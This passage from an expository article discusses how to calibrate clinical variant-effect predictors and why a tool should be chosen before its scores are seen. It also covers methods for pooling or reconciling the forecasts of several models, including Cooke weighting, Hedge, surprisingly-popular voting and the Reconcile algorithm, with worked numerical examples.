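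The researchers checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants that had entered ClinVar during the following year. The evidence was as strong as the grades required, except that one tool fell slightly short of the moderate grade. Four tools (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could provide strong evidence of harm and at least moderate evidence of harmlessness. ClinGen recommends these four for most purposes, but allows the others at their calibrated strengths.

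Some laboratories worried that the new thresholds would label too many variants as harmful. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) applied the four recommended tools to the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The typical person had about 75 rare missense variants in disease-related genes, and each tool gave strong evidence of harm for a median of one. That variant would still count as uncertain without other supporting evidence, because even the label "likely pathogenic" requires a 90% probability of harm.

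The calibration also showed that many laboratories had been using cut-offs that were too lenient. They had applied the developers' recommended cut-offs for SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and a third tool, CADD, but at those cut-offs none of the three supplied even supporting evidence of harm. CADD's cut-off of 20 fell in the range that counts as moderate evidence that a variant is *harmless*. At that cut-off, CADD labelled 65.1% of the rare variants in a population database as damaging, about 15 times the estimated share of harmful ones. Even when two or all three tools gave scores at or just beyond their cut-offs, the evidence fell short of supporting. More extreme scores could still qualify as evidence of harm.

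### Why the choice must come first

ClinGen instructs laboratories to use a single tool with its calibrated thresholds, and to select it before seeing its scores and preferably before seeing any other evidence about the variant. Stenton and colleagues warn laboratories not to "cherry pick". A laboratory that has chosen a tool that can provide at most moderate evidence cannot switch to another tool to get strong evidence.

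Choosing a tool after seeing the results can raise the user's error rate, even if every tool is as accurate as certified. Suppose five tools each wrongly flag 5% of harmless variants, and their errors are independent. The chance that none of them flags a particular harmless variant is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A user who may pick any tool after seeing the results can therefore find a false alarm for about 23% of harmless variants, more than four times the rate for a single tool.

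If each tool also flags 80% of harmful variants, a flag from a tool chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16, which raises the probability of harm from 4.41% to about 42%. A user who checks all five tools will find at least one flag for nearly every harmful variant, but also for 23% of the harmless ones. This lowers the ratio to about 4.4 and the probability of harm to 17%. If the laboratory's report mentions only the tool that flagged the variant, the doctor will assume the probability is about 42%.

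The error is worst when only one of the five tools has flagged the variant. With these figures, that result is about 32 times more likely for a harmless variant than for a harmful one. The five results together are good evidence that the variant is harmless, but a report that mentions only the flag would present it as probably more dangerous than average.

Real tools do not err independently, so the true inflation is smaller than in this example. Pejaver and colleagues found correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 between the scores of SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD. If the five tools were exact copies, the false alarm rate would stay at 5%, but choosing between them would make no difference. Whenever the tools differ, choosing one after seeing their scores adds false alarms that were not included in the calibration.

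This can happen without dishonesty. A geneticist who suspects that a variant explains a child's illness may find the tool that agrees more convincing. *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Predictor Concordance* (2026) shows that tools often conflict over variants in a gene linked to inherited high cholesterol. REVEL and a newer tool, AlphaMissense, both scored 566 of the study's 1,092 uncertain variants and clearly conflicted on 170. In 168 of those conflicts, REVEL indicated harm and AlphaMissense indicated harmlessness, so a laboratory that wanted to find harm would know to cite REVEL.

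Choosing in advance removes that freedom, but it does not show which tool is right about the 168 variants. If one laboratory has committed to REVEL and another to AlphaMissense, they could give the same patient opposite evidence even though both followed the rule. ClinGen's thresholds would reduce such conflicts by treating mid-range scores as no evidence, but could not eliminate them.

### Extending the rule to newer tools

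AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, is one of several tools that use recent advances in protein modelling. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) calibrated it and two others, ESM1b and VARITY, in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. All three could provide strong evidence that some variants are harmful, but they were at best modestly better than the four tools ClinGen already recommended.

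The developers' cut-offs again proved too lenient. AlphaMissense's developers recommended a threshold of 0.564 for harm, but a score needs to reach 0.792 to count as supporting evidence and 0.990 to count as strong evidence. Bergquist and colleagues argue that outsiders should do the calibration, because developers' knowledge of their own methods and data can influence their tests without their noticing. A fourth tool, EVE, had no scores for about half the harmless variants in the calibration set. The genes it left out also had an unusual mix of harmful and harmless variants, so the researchers did not recommend it for clinical use.

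Abderrazzaq, Singh and colleagues (2026) extended the method to short insertions and deletions that add or remove amino acids but leave the rest of the protein's sequence intact. In *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification*, they calibrated eight tools for these variants. They estimated that 4.6% of rare deletions in disease-related genes are harmful, compared with 0.8% of insertions, so they set separate thresholds for the two. None of the tools supplied strong evidence of harm.

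They kept the rule that a laboratory should select a single predictor before scoring a variant, although it may select one for insertions and another for deletions. They kept it because they had calibrated each tool individually and nobody had evaluated the tools together. This reason doesn't rule out that a calibrated combination might do better than any single tool, but a laboratory that improvises a combination can't know how reliable its result is.

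Certifying a tool also doesn't settle how a variant should be classified, because people still have to combine the tool's evidence with everything else. ClinGen and three professional bodies are drafting a new standard that adds up all the evidence in points. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave clinical laboratories the same evidence on 30 variants. For 28 of them, more than 90% of the classifications matched when the only choices were harmful, uncertain and harmless. The standard is not final, and ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists changes to the points calculation as late as July.

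### What a laboratory gives up

A laboratory that uses only one tool will miss errors that a second could have revealed. Álvarez de la Campa and colleagues describe three disease-causing variants that four programs classified correctly and PolyPhen-2 missed. A laboratory that had committed to PolyPhen-2 would have had no reason to check these results. PolyPhen-2 compares a human protein with its relatives in other species, and in each case the harmful amino acid appeared in one of those species, which is probably why PolyPhen-2 missed the variant. When the researchers removed the three sequences responsible, PolyPhen-2 classified all three variants correctly.

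This is a real loss, but the rule still allows a laboratory to combine models by a formula fixed in advance. REVEL and BayesDel, for example, each combine the scores of several other tools into one. ClinGen can calibrate such a combination as if it were a single tool, because the developers settled its formula beforehand. The rule excludes combinations that a user makes up after seeing the scores, and those whose results nobody has calibrated.

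Relying on one tool also has practical drawbacks. REVEL had no score for a median of 10 rare variants per person in the study by Stenton and colleagues. Thresholds apply only to the version of a tool that the researchers tested, so an update can invalidate them. Abderrazzaq and colleagues could not find working software for PROVEAN, an older tool, and laboratories may be able to use it only through a website.

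A more serious problem is that a tool can be well calibrated on average and still mislead for a particular gene. Chen and colleagues examined REVEL's scores for MSH2, a gene linked to inherited cancer. The general thresholds gave evidence in the correct direction for only 53% of the variants of known effect, compared with 93% for thresholds calibrated to MSH2. Any broad certificate has this limitation, because good performance across 1,914 genes does not guarantee good performance on a given patient's gene.

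ClinGen allows expert panels to choose a different tool or different thresholds for a gene they know well, provided they decide beforehand. But few genes have enough variants of known effect to calibrate a tool for that gene alone. Chen and colleagues could do this with at least one tool for only 132 genes, about 3% of those with an established link to disease. For most of the others, they pooled variants from parts of proteins where a tool's scores followed a similar pattern. This usually improved on the general thresholds, but less than separate calibration did.

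### When the test data are not independent

All of these thresholds depend on the classified variants being a fair test, and a tool's training data can make the test unfair. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The test may include variants whose classifications were used to train the tool, or it may include different variants from the same genes. In the second case, if nearly all the training variants in a gene were harmful, a tool can score well by treating every variant in that gene as harmful, but it will then misclassify the harmless ones.

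Pejaver and colleagues dealt with the first problem by removing known training variants, including those used by the tools that REVEL and BayesDel combine. INDELpred, a tool for insertions and deletions, lost about half its calibration variants this way, which made its thresholds less certain and therefore stricter. Removing training variants does not solve the second problem, because other variants from the same genes remain.

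The answers may also depend on the tools. Laboratories use computer predictions to help classify variants, and those classifications enter ClinVar, where researchers use them to test the tools. A tool that helped produce a classification will tend to agree with it. Stenton and colleagues acknowledge that the 2022 calibration assumed that tools had played no major part in classifying the variants. That assumption was easier to defend when predictions counted only as supporting evidence. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (2025) warns that the stronger grades now available may already have influenced recent classifications and inflated the tools' apparent accuracy. ClinGen's success in getting laboratories to use the tools could therefore make it harder to recertify them.

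One remedy is to test the tools on variants that experts can classify without them. ClinGen's expert panels record every piece of evidence they use, so Chen and colleagues could remove the computer predictions and keep only the variants that the remaining evidence was enough to classify. They found at least 10 such variants in each of 16 genes. With thresholds calibrated for each gene, REVEL's evidence agreed with 83% to 100% of these classifications, depending on the gene. This agreement is reassuring, but the test covered only a few well-studied genes.

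Many other fields have far fewer cases to calibrate on. The fertility study included 110 patients, barely enough to fill one of the score windows that ClinGen's method uses. A clinic could still commit to one of the five models before seeing any predictions, so that it couldn't pick the model whose answer it liked best. But it would not know how much weight to give that model's prediction.

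## Combining the models' predictions by weight

A clinic that commits in advance to one of the five fertility models ignores the other four predictions. Another view is that the clinic should combine all five predictions into one probability using a fixed formula. Statisticians call this pooling. It needs only the models' outputs, so it works even when the models are opaque. The main decisions are which formula to use and how much weight to give each model.

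### Two formulas

The simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted average of probabilities that *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces back at least to 1961. If n models give an event probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the pooled probability P is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the pooled odds are the weighted geometric mean of the models' odds:

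P/(1 − P) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

Suppose one model gives a patient a 0.9 chance of pregnancy and another gives her 0.3. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.60. The two odds are 9 and 0.43, and their geometric mean is √(9 × 0.43) = 1.96, so the logarithmic pool is 1.96/2.96, or about 0.66. If the first model has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the linear pool rises to 0.78 and the logarithmic pool to about 0.83.

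The formulas differ most when one model is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, for which the logarithmic pool is about 0.03. The linear pool would be about 0.25. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites as an advantage of logarithmic pooling that it takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. The same property lets one model rule out an outcome, because a single forecast of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero whatever the other models predict, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains. A clinic using this pool would have to prevent forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, or one faulty model could override the other four.

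As long as the weights add up to 1, neither pool can be more confident than its most confident member, which can make it underconfident. In Goldman's example, two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time justify about 94% confidence when they agree, but both pools would stay at 80%. To reach 94%, the logarithmic pool has to give each expert a weight of 1 instead of one half, so that their separate odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1. If the second expert merely copies the first, 80% is correct. The right total weight therefore depends on the effective number of models, which is the number of fully independent models that would carry as much information as the actual group.

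### Weights from questions with known answers

In 1991, the decision analyst Roger Cooke set out the classical model, a method of weighting experts by testing them. The experts answer seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each seed question, such as how much rain fell in a certain month, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the seed questions. The calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test, or roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these percentages by at least as much as this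 expert did.

With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. If the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half the answers fell outside the expert's stated ranges, and the score is about 0.0001.

An expert could become well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also rewards informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and informativeness scores, usually drops experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and uses the products as weights in a linear pool. Calibration normally determines which expert gets more weight. The second expert in the example would need to be more than 4,000 times as informative as the first to get the same weight.

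Critics object that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst chooses. They also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives experts their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* adds that a single unusual event can affect many seed questions at once. If the questions all concern rainfall in one freak year, a well-calibrated expert may miss most of them and lose nearly all weight.

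Human experts have limited time to answer seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the Classical Method probably needs more than 10. Models can easily answer thousands, so the number of questions is limited by how many cases have known outcomes. A fertility clinic could use former patients' records, giving each model the information available before treatment and scoring its prediction against what happened.

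Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to language models. They used multiple-choice exam questions from two public benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and set aside 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds. Each model gave a probability for every answer option. They replaced Cooke's calibration score with the average logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Each model got a separate weight for each subject.

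Giving a model a separate weight for each subject helps when it is good at some subjects and bad at others. Zheng and Zhang tested this by adding five artificial experts to three real models. In one version, the artificial experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, equal weights gave 67.4% accuracy, one overall weight per expert gave 84.7%, and separate weights by subject gave 88.9%. But separate weights need more data. With seven real models on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty.

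Public benchmarks make risky seeds for the same reason that ClinGen's testers removed known training variants: a model may already have learned the answers.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026) shows how much this can matter. Douven asked 15 language models for the probability of events listed on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Among the 11 models with enough older questions to compare, accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on events settled before the model's training data ended. On 94 questions settled after every model's training had ended, the ranking changed considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of the movement is probably chance, given so few questions, but weights based on the older questions would still have favoured the wrong models.

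The safest seeds are therefore cases whose outcomes became known after training ended, or private records that no developer has seen. Each new version of a model may need new seeds.

### Weights that change with the record

Multiplicative weights, an algorithm also known as Hedge, does without a separate test and learns from cases as their outcomes arrive:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. For each new case, report the weighted average of the models' forecasts.
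3. Once the outcome is known, give each model a loss between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a number that controls how fast the weights change. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

A common loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the models that forecast 0.9 and 0.3 start with equal weights, and the patient becomes pregnant. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.49. With η = 1, their weights change to about 0.62 and 0.38. If they made the same forecasts for the next patient, their pooled forecast would be 0.67 instead of 0.60.

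The algorithm comes with a mathematical guarantee. With N models, T rounds and a suitable η, the pool's total loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most

√((T/2) ln N)

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has picked to cause trouble, and whether or not the models make the same mistakes. The user does not need to know beforehand which model will turn out best. The loss must be one, such as the Brier score, for which the loss of an average forecast is never higher than the average of the separate forecasts' losses.

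With five models, the limit after 1,000 rounds is about 28 in total, or 0.03 a round. After 20 rounds it is about 4, or 0.20 a round. An excess of 0.20 could raise an excellent Brier score of 0.05 to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Over all 110 patients in the fertility study, the limit would still be about 0.09 a patient. These are worst cases, and the algorithm usually does better, but the guarantee is weak when the record is short. The limit rises slowly as models are added, and with 50 models instead of five it is only about 0.04 a round after 1,000 rounds.

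The guarantee is only relative to the best model in the group, so if all five are poor, the pool may be poor too. It also depends on losses having an upper limit. The logarithmic score that Zheng and Zhang used has no such limit, because a model can give a probability close to zero to something that then happens. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* addresses this harder case for logarithmic pools.

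Updating the weights after every patient would also complicate certification. Unlike REVEL's fixed formula, the pool would soon differ from the version the certifier tested, so the certifier would have to approve the updating procedure instead.

### When there is no record

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that can work on a single question without any track record. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

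One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly answer yes, because they know Philadelphia as a large historic city. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg answer no, but many of them expect to be outvoted. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

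The theory behind this compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. People know these two percentages but not which world they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If the actual yes vote is 60%, it is lower than predicted, and the method selects "no" even though most people voted yes.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. On the art questions, the majority vote could be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had about a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the majority did so only about 10% of the time. This happened because most professionals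 reasoned that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared assumption once for every voter.

The method assumes that an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false, and that people have a fair idea of how the vote would split in either case. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon notes that if people have no idea and predict an even split, the method returns the majority's answer. The crowd must also collectively have enough evidence to settle the question, and it must be large enough for the percentages to be informative. With five models, the share of yes votes can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

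A more basic obstacle is that fertility models predict pregnancies and can't predict one another's answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimates these missing predictions from how often models had given each pair of answers across many questions. In a simulation of four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on two-choice questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular method 79.9%. The paper also proves that, when models err independently, majority voting gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than the surprisingly popular method does.

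This is weak evidence against the original method. The simulated models made independent errors, so there were no questions like the Philadelphia one, on which most of the group shares a mistake. The paper also inferred the predictions instead of asking for them. Real language models do share misconceptions, and a user could ask them how other models would answer.

Ai and colleagues found another way to set weights without knowing the correct answers. If each question has two possible answers and the models' errors are independent, the best weight for a model's vote is ln[x/(1 − x)], where x is its accuracy. One model that is right 80% of the time then outweighs three that are right 60% of the time. The researchers estimated the accuracies from how often the models agreed, since under these assumptions accurate models agree more often than inaccurate ones. If two models make the same mistakes,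 however, their agreement may make them seem more accurate than they are and give both too much weight.

### Whether pools beat the best model

The squared error of a linear pool with equal weights is never higher than the average squared error of its members. This is because the pool's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the average squared distance between their forecasts and the pool's (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*). The pool therefore improves on the average by more when the models' forecasts differ more. For example, if two models forecast 0.9 and 0.3, the pool's forecast is 0.6. If the event happens, the models' average squared error is (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, the average squared distance is 0.09, and the pool's squared error is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

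The pool still did much worse than the better model, whose error was 0.01, so beating the average member is a low standard. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging 10 forecasts worked substantially better than using one picked at random, but a clinic wants to know whether a pool beats the best model it could have used.

The table compares three studies on that point. "Equal weights" means a majority vote or a plain average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested only a majority vote. In UltraFeedback, models predict which of two answers people would prefer, and in ARMMAN, they predict which women are likely to drop out of a maternal health programme.

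| Study and task | Best single model | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Zhang, MMLU, three models | 93.8% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Zheng and Zhang, MMLU-Pro, three models | 87.8% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Zheng and Zhang, MMLU, seven models | 93.5% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| Zheng and Zhang, MMLU-Pro, seven models | 88.0% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Ai and colleagues, UltraFeedback, four models | 73.1% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
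| Ai and colleagues, MMLU, four models | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Ai and colleagues, ARMMAN, four models | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | not tested |

Combining the models' predictions with equal weights did worse than using the best model alone in seven of the eight comparisons. Estimated weights did better than the best model in five of seven comparisons, but always by less than one percentage point. In the Colombian study, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

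Pooling did more to reduce confident mistakes. In Zheng and Zhang's test of seven models on MMLU-Pro, the best single model was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% for the weighted pool. The plain average also had a rate of 1.8%, so the weights contributed little to the improvement. It came from averaging, which makes extreme forecasts more moderate.

Results were similar for forecasts of real events. On Douven's 94 later questions, the plain average of 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always forecasting 50%. Two pools with weights learned from earlier questions scored 0.241 and 0.264. Both beat every individual model, but only the first beat the constant forecast, and only slightly. The models had to answer without searching the web. The better pool gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a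 higher forecast from any of those nine lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can be useful statistically, but using them is hard to describe as trusting those models as experts.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two weaker models can together match the strongest model in their group. It uses forecasts by 70 models in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. The researchers learned weights from half the questions and tested them on the other half. At least one pair matched the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups, but the researchers identified those pairs only after the test. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model when their forecasts were combined with learned weights, and 6% did so with a plain average. Larger pools helped little. At least one pool of three models succeeded in 12 groups,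 and the count was 11 for pools of four and for pools of five.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best mixture used four models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Excluding it lowered the best achievable score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the mixtures on the same questions they used to score them, which probably exaggerates the gains. They also allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, which ruled out taking all five from a single model.

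Pooling can also make predictions worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about which new business ventures would do best. Every large group tested, including all 20 language models, did worse than the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and so did the top three models combined. Adding the best human expert's predictions to Gemini's also lowered the score.

These results favour learned weights over equal ones when there is a good record to learn from. But a clinic with enough past cases to set weights usually has enough to identify its best model, and using that model alone would lose little accuracy. The case for pooling is stronger when several models are about equally good but make different mistakes, or when nobody can tell which is best.

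### The conflict behind an average

A pooled probability can hide a disagreement that matters to the person making the decision. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), a governor must decide whether to evacuate Miami, and three models put the chance of a hurricane landfall at 10%, 25% and 70%. Their plain average is 35%, the same as if all three had forecast 35%.

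If the governor has to decide immediately, the difference may not matter. Suppose an evacuation costs $100 million and prevents a loss of $400 million if the hurricane strikes. Evacuating is worthwhile if the chance of landfall exceeds 25%, so a trustworthy estimate of 35% justifies evacuating, however the models produced it.

The models' disagreement matters if the governor can wait and learn more. Suppose the three models are equally likely to be right, and a reconnaissance flight could show which one is. If the 70% model is right, the governor evacuates at a cost of $100 million. If the 25% model is right, either choice has an expected cost of $100 million. If the 10% model is right, staying put has an expected cost of $40 million. The average is $80 million, which is $20 million less than evacuating without the flight, so the flight is worth up to $20 million. If all three models had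 forecast 35%, the flight would have no disagreement to resolve and would save nothing.

Disagreement between models sometimes carries little information. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four AI agents picked the same result in 92% of 104 football matches. They split on only eight, which were also nearly even in the betting market. The agents' forecasts followed the market's so closely that pooling them would have added almost nothing, and their disagreements mostly reflected small differences in the probabilities they gave for close matches.

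When two models' forecasts are as far apart as 0.9 and 0.3, a clinic can report the pooled figure of 0.60 together with both forecasts and their weights. A patient who must decide that day can use the 0.60, while one who has time can ask her doctor whether another test might explain why the models differ.

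## Using disagreement to find and correct errors

If a clinic pools two conflicting forecasts without changing the models, they will disagree again about the next similar patient. The clinic could instead use the disagreement to find an error. If one model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of pregnancy and another gives the same group 30%, at least one is wrong. The clinic can check how many such patients became pregnant and correct the model that was further off.

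*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure called Reconcile. It starts from the problem that nobody can measure one patient's chance of pregnancy, because she has the treatment once and it either works or fails. With enough records, though, we can measure the success rate of a large group. If a model's average prediction for that group is wrong, its predictions for some members must also be wrong.

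### How Reconcile works

The user chooses two numbers. The first, ε, is how far apart two predictions must be to count as a disagreement. The second, α, is the share of cases on which the user will tolerate disagreement. Reconcile then goes through these steps:

1. Find every case on which the two models differ by more than ε. Stop if these cases make up less than a share α of the total.
2. Split them into a group where model A's prediction is higher and a group where model B's is higher.
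3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the actual rate of the outcome.
4. Pick the model and group with the costliest error, taking into account both the size of the gap and the number of cases. Shift all of that model's predictions in the group by the gap.
5. Go back to step 1 with the corrected model.

The split in step 2 keeps differences from cancelling out. If A were higher than B for half of the disputed patients and lower for the rest, the two averages might match even though the models disagreed about each of them.

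Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with known outcomes. For 200 of them, A predicts a 0.7 chance of pregnancy and B predicts 0.3. Of these 200, 120 became pregnant, a rate of 0.6. A is 0.1 too high and B is 0.3 too low, so Reconcile raises B's predictions for this group by 0.3. This lowers B's mean squared error over all patients by 0.018, which is the group's share of the patients times the square of the correction (0.2 × 0.3²).

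Adding up the errors gives the same answer. Before the correction, B's squared error was 0.49 for each of the 120 patients who became pregnant and 0.09 for each of the other 80, for a total of 66. After the correction, it was 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 48. The reduction of 18, averaged over 1,000 patients, is 0.018. The models now differ by 0.1 on this group. That counts as agreement if ε is 0.2, but if ε is 0.05, Reconcile would go on to lower A's predictions by 0.1.

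Roth and colleagues prove that every correction lowers the corrected model's squared error and that the process ends in near agreement. In each group of disputed cases, the two models' average predictions are more than ε apart, so at least one of them differs from the actual rate by ε/2 or more. The larger group contains at least half of the disputed cases. Correcting the worst error therefore lowers that model's mean squared error by at least αε²/8, or αε²/16 once the procedure has rounded the correction. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models differ by more than ε on a share of cases smaller than α.

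None of this requires anyone to see inside the models. If two people accept the same data but have equally accurate models that disagree widely, at least one of the models can always be improved. This is consistent with Marx and colleagues' finding of many such conflicting models for predicting rearrest, because they considered only linear models, and a linear model with a correction for one group is usually no longer linear. Predictive multiplicity can therefore persist because developers insist on a certain type of model. They may have good reason to, since each correction makes a simple formula harder to read.

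The final models will still make conflicting predictions for some people, perhaps 1% of patients. Roth and colleagues argue that such cases are now rare enough to deserve special treatment. An institution could send these cases to a panel of experts or act on whichever prediction favours the person concerned.

A "contestable" model comes with a fixed sample of cases whose outcomes are known. Anyone who thinks the model is wrong about some group can name the group. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is far enough from the average outcome in the sample, whoever maintains the model must correct it. Each successful challenge lowers the model's error, so only a limited number can succeed, and one sample can be used to check a very large number of challenges. A certifying body could hold such a sample and make its certificate conditional on the developer accepting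 these corrections.

### Tests on real data

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports the first tests of Reconcile, which used five public datasets, including the COMPAS records. The researchers looked for pairs of models with similar squared errors whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. They trained the models on 60% of each dataset, ran Reconcile on another 20% and measured the results on the rest. In 4,517 runs, Reconcile never needed more than seven rounds, while the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly every run, and the models' errors generally fell too.

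To combine a larger set of models, the researchers reconciled two, then reconciled one of the results with a third, and so on. The final model's average squared error was 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote and 0.012 lower than that of a model picked at random. Where the models predicted a number instead of a yes or no, plain averaging replaced voting and beat Reconcile by 0.130. The order of the models also affected the final error, which on a dataset about income was 0.146 for one order and 0.155 for another.

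Reconcile handled bad models better. When the researchers replaced some models with random guessers, two or three were enough to ruin a majority vote, while Reconcile kept its advantage until every model was guessing. This is a strength, but the comparison favored Reconcile because it learned from the outcomes in the second part of the data, which votes and plain averages ignore. A harder test would have compared it with pools whose weights came from the same outcomes.

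Haghighat and colleagues extended the method to 25 models at once. Their version starts with the two models that disagree most and finds which did worse on the disputed cases. It then moves that model's predictions partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models. The correction stands only if it reduces the model's error on cases set aside for checking. Across four datasets, the rate at which pairs of models differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91% to 99.8%.

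Accuracy changed little, by between −0.7% and +2.6% compared with a plain average of the original models, and the best single model did slightly better on three of the four datasets. Moving models towards their common average would reduce disagreement even if that average were wrong, so the large fall in disagreement is not evidence of a large gain in accuracy. The main benefit of lower disagreement is that a person's prediction no longer depends much on which of the 25 models an institution uses.

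### Agreeing on probabilities but not on decisions

Two models can predict similar probabilities and still recommend different actions for many people. If one model gives a patient a 51% chance of illness and the other gives 49%, a clinic that treats anyone above 50% would treat the patient if it used the first model and send them home if it used the second. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, proved that the Reconcile algorithm can make decisions worse even as it makes predictions more accurate.

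Their proof uses two groups of equal size, one in which nobody is ill and one in which everybody is. With one choice of numbers, the models' predictions are as follows:

| Model | Group with nobody ill | Group with everybody ill |
|---|---|---|
| A, before correction | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| A, after correction | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Half of the patients are ill. B's average prediction is 0.50 and A's is 0.40, so Reconcile (with ε below 0.1) raises all of A's predictions by 0.1. The models now agree exactly, and A's mean squared error has fallen from 0.3125 to 0.3025. But before the update, A recommended treating nobody, which was right for half of the patients. It now recommends treating all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

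The example is extreme, since a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better than either model. But the same thing can happen on a smaller scale whenever a correction moves people's predictions across a threshold. Du and colleagues propose a modified procedure that finds cases where the models recommend different actions. It corrects the model whose estimates of those actions' losses are less accurate, then adjusts that model again so that, among people for whom it recommends the same action, its average predictions match the average outcomes.

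The modified procedure was tested on photographs of skin lesions, using two neural networks that were each about 88% accurate at choosing among seven diagnoses. It reduced the loss from wrong treatment decisions by more than Reconcile did, but reduced squared error by less. To use it, a clinic has to state in advance how bad each kind of mistake is, which is a value judgment on which patients may differ.

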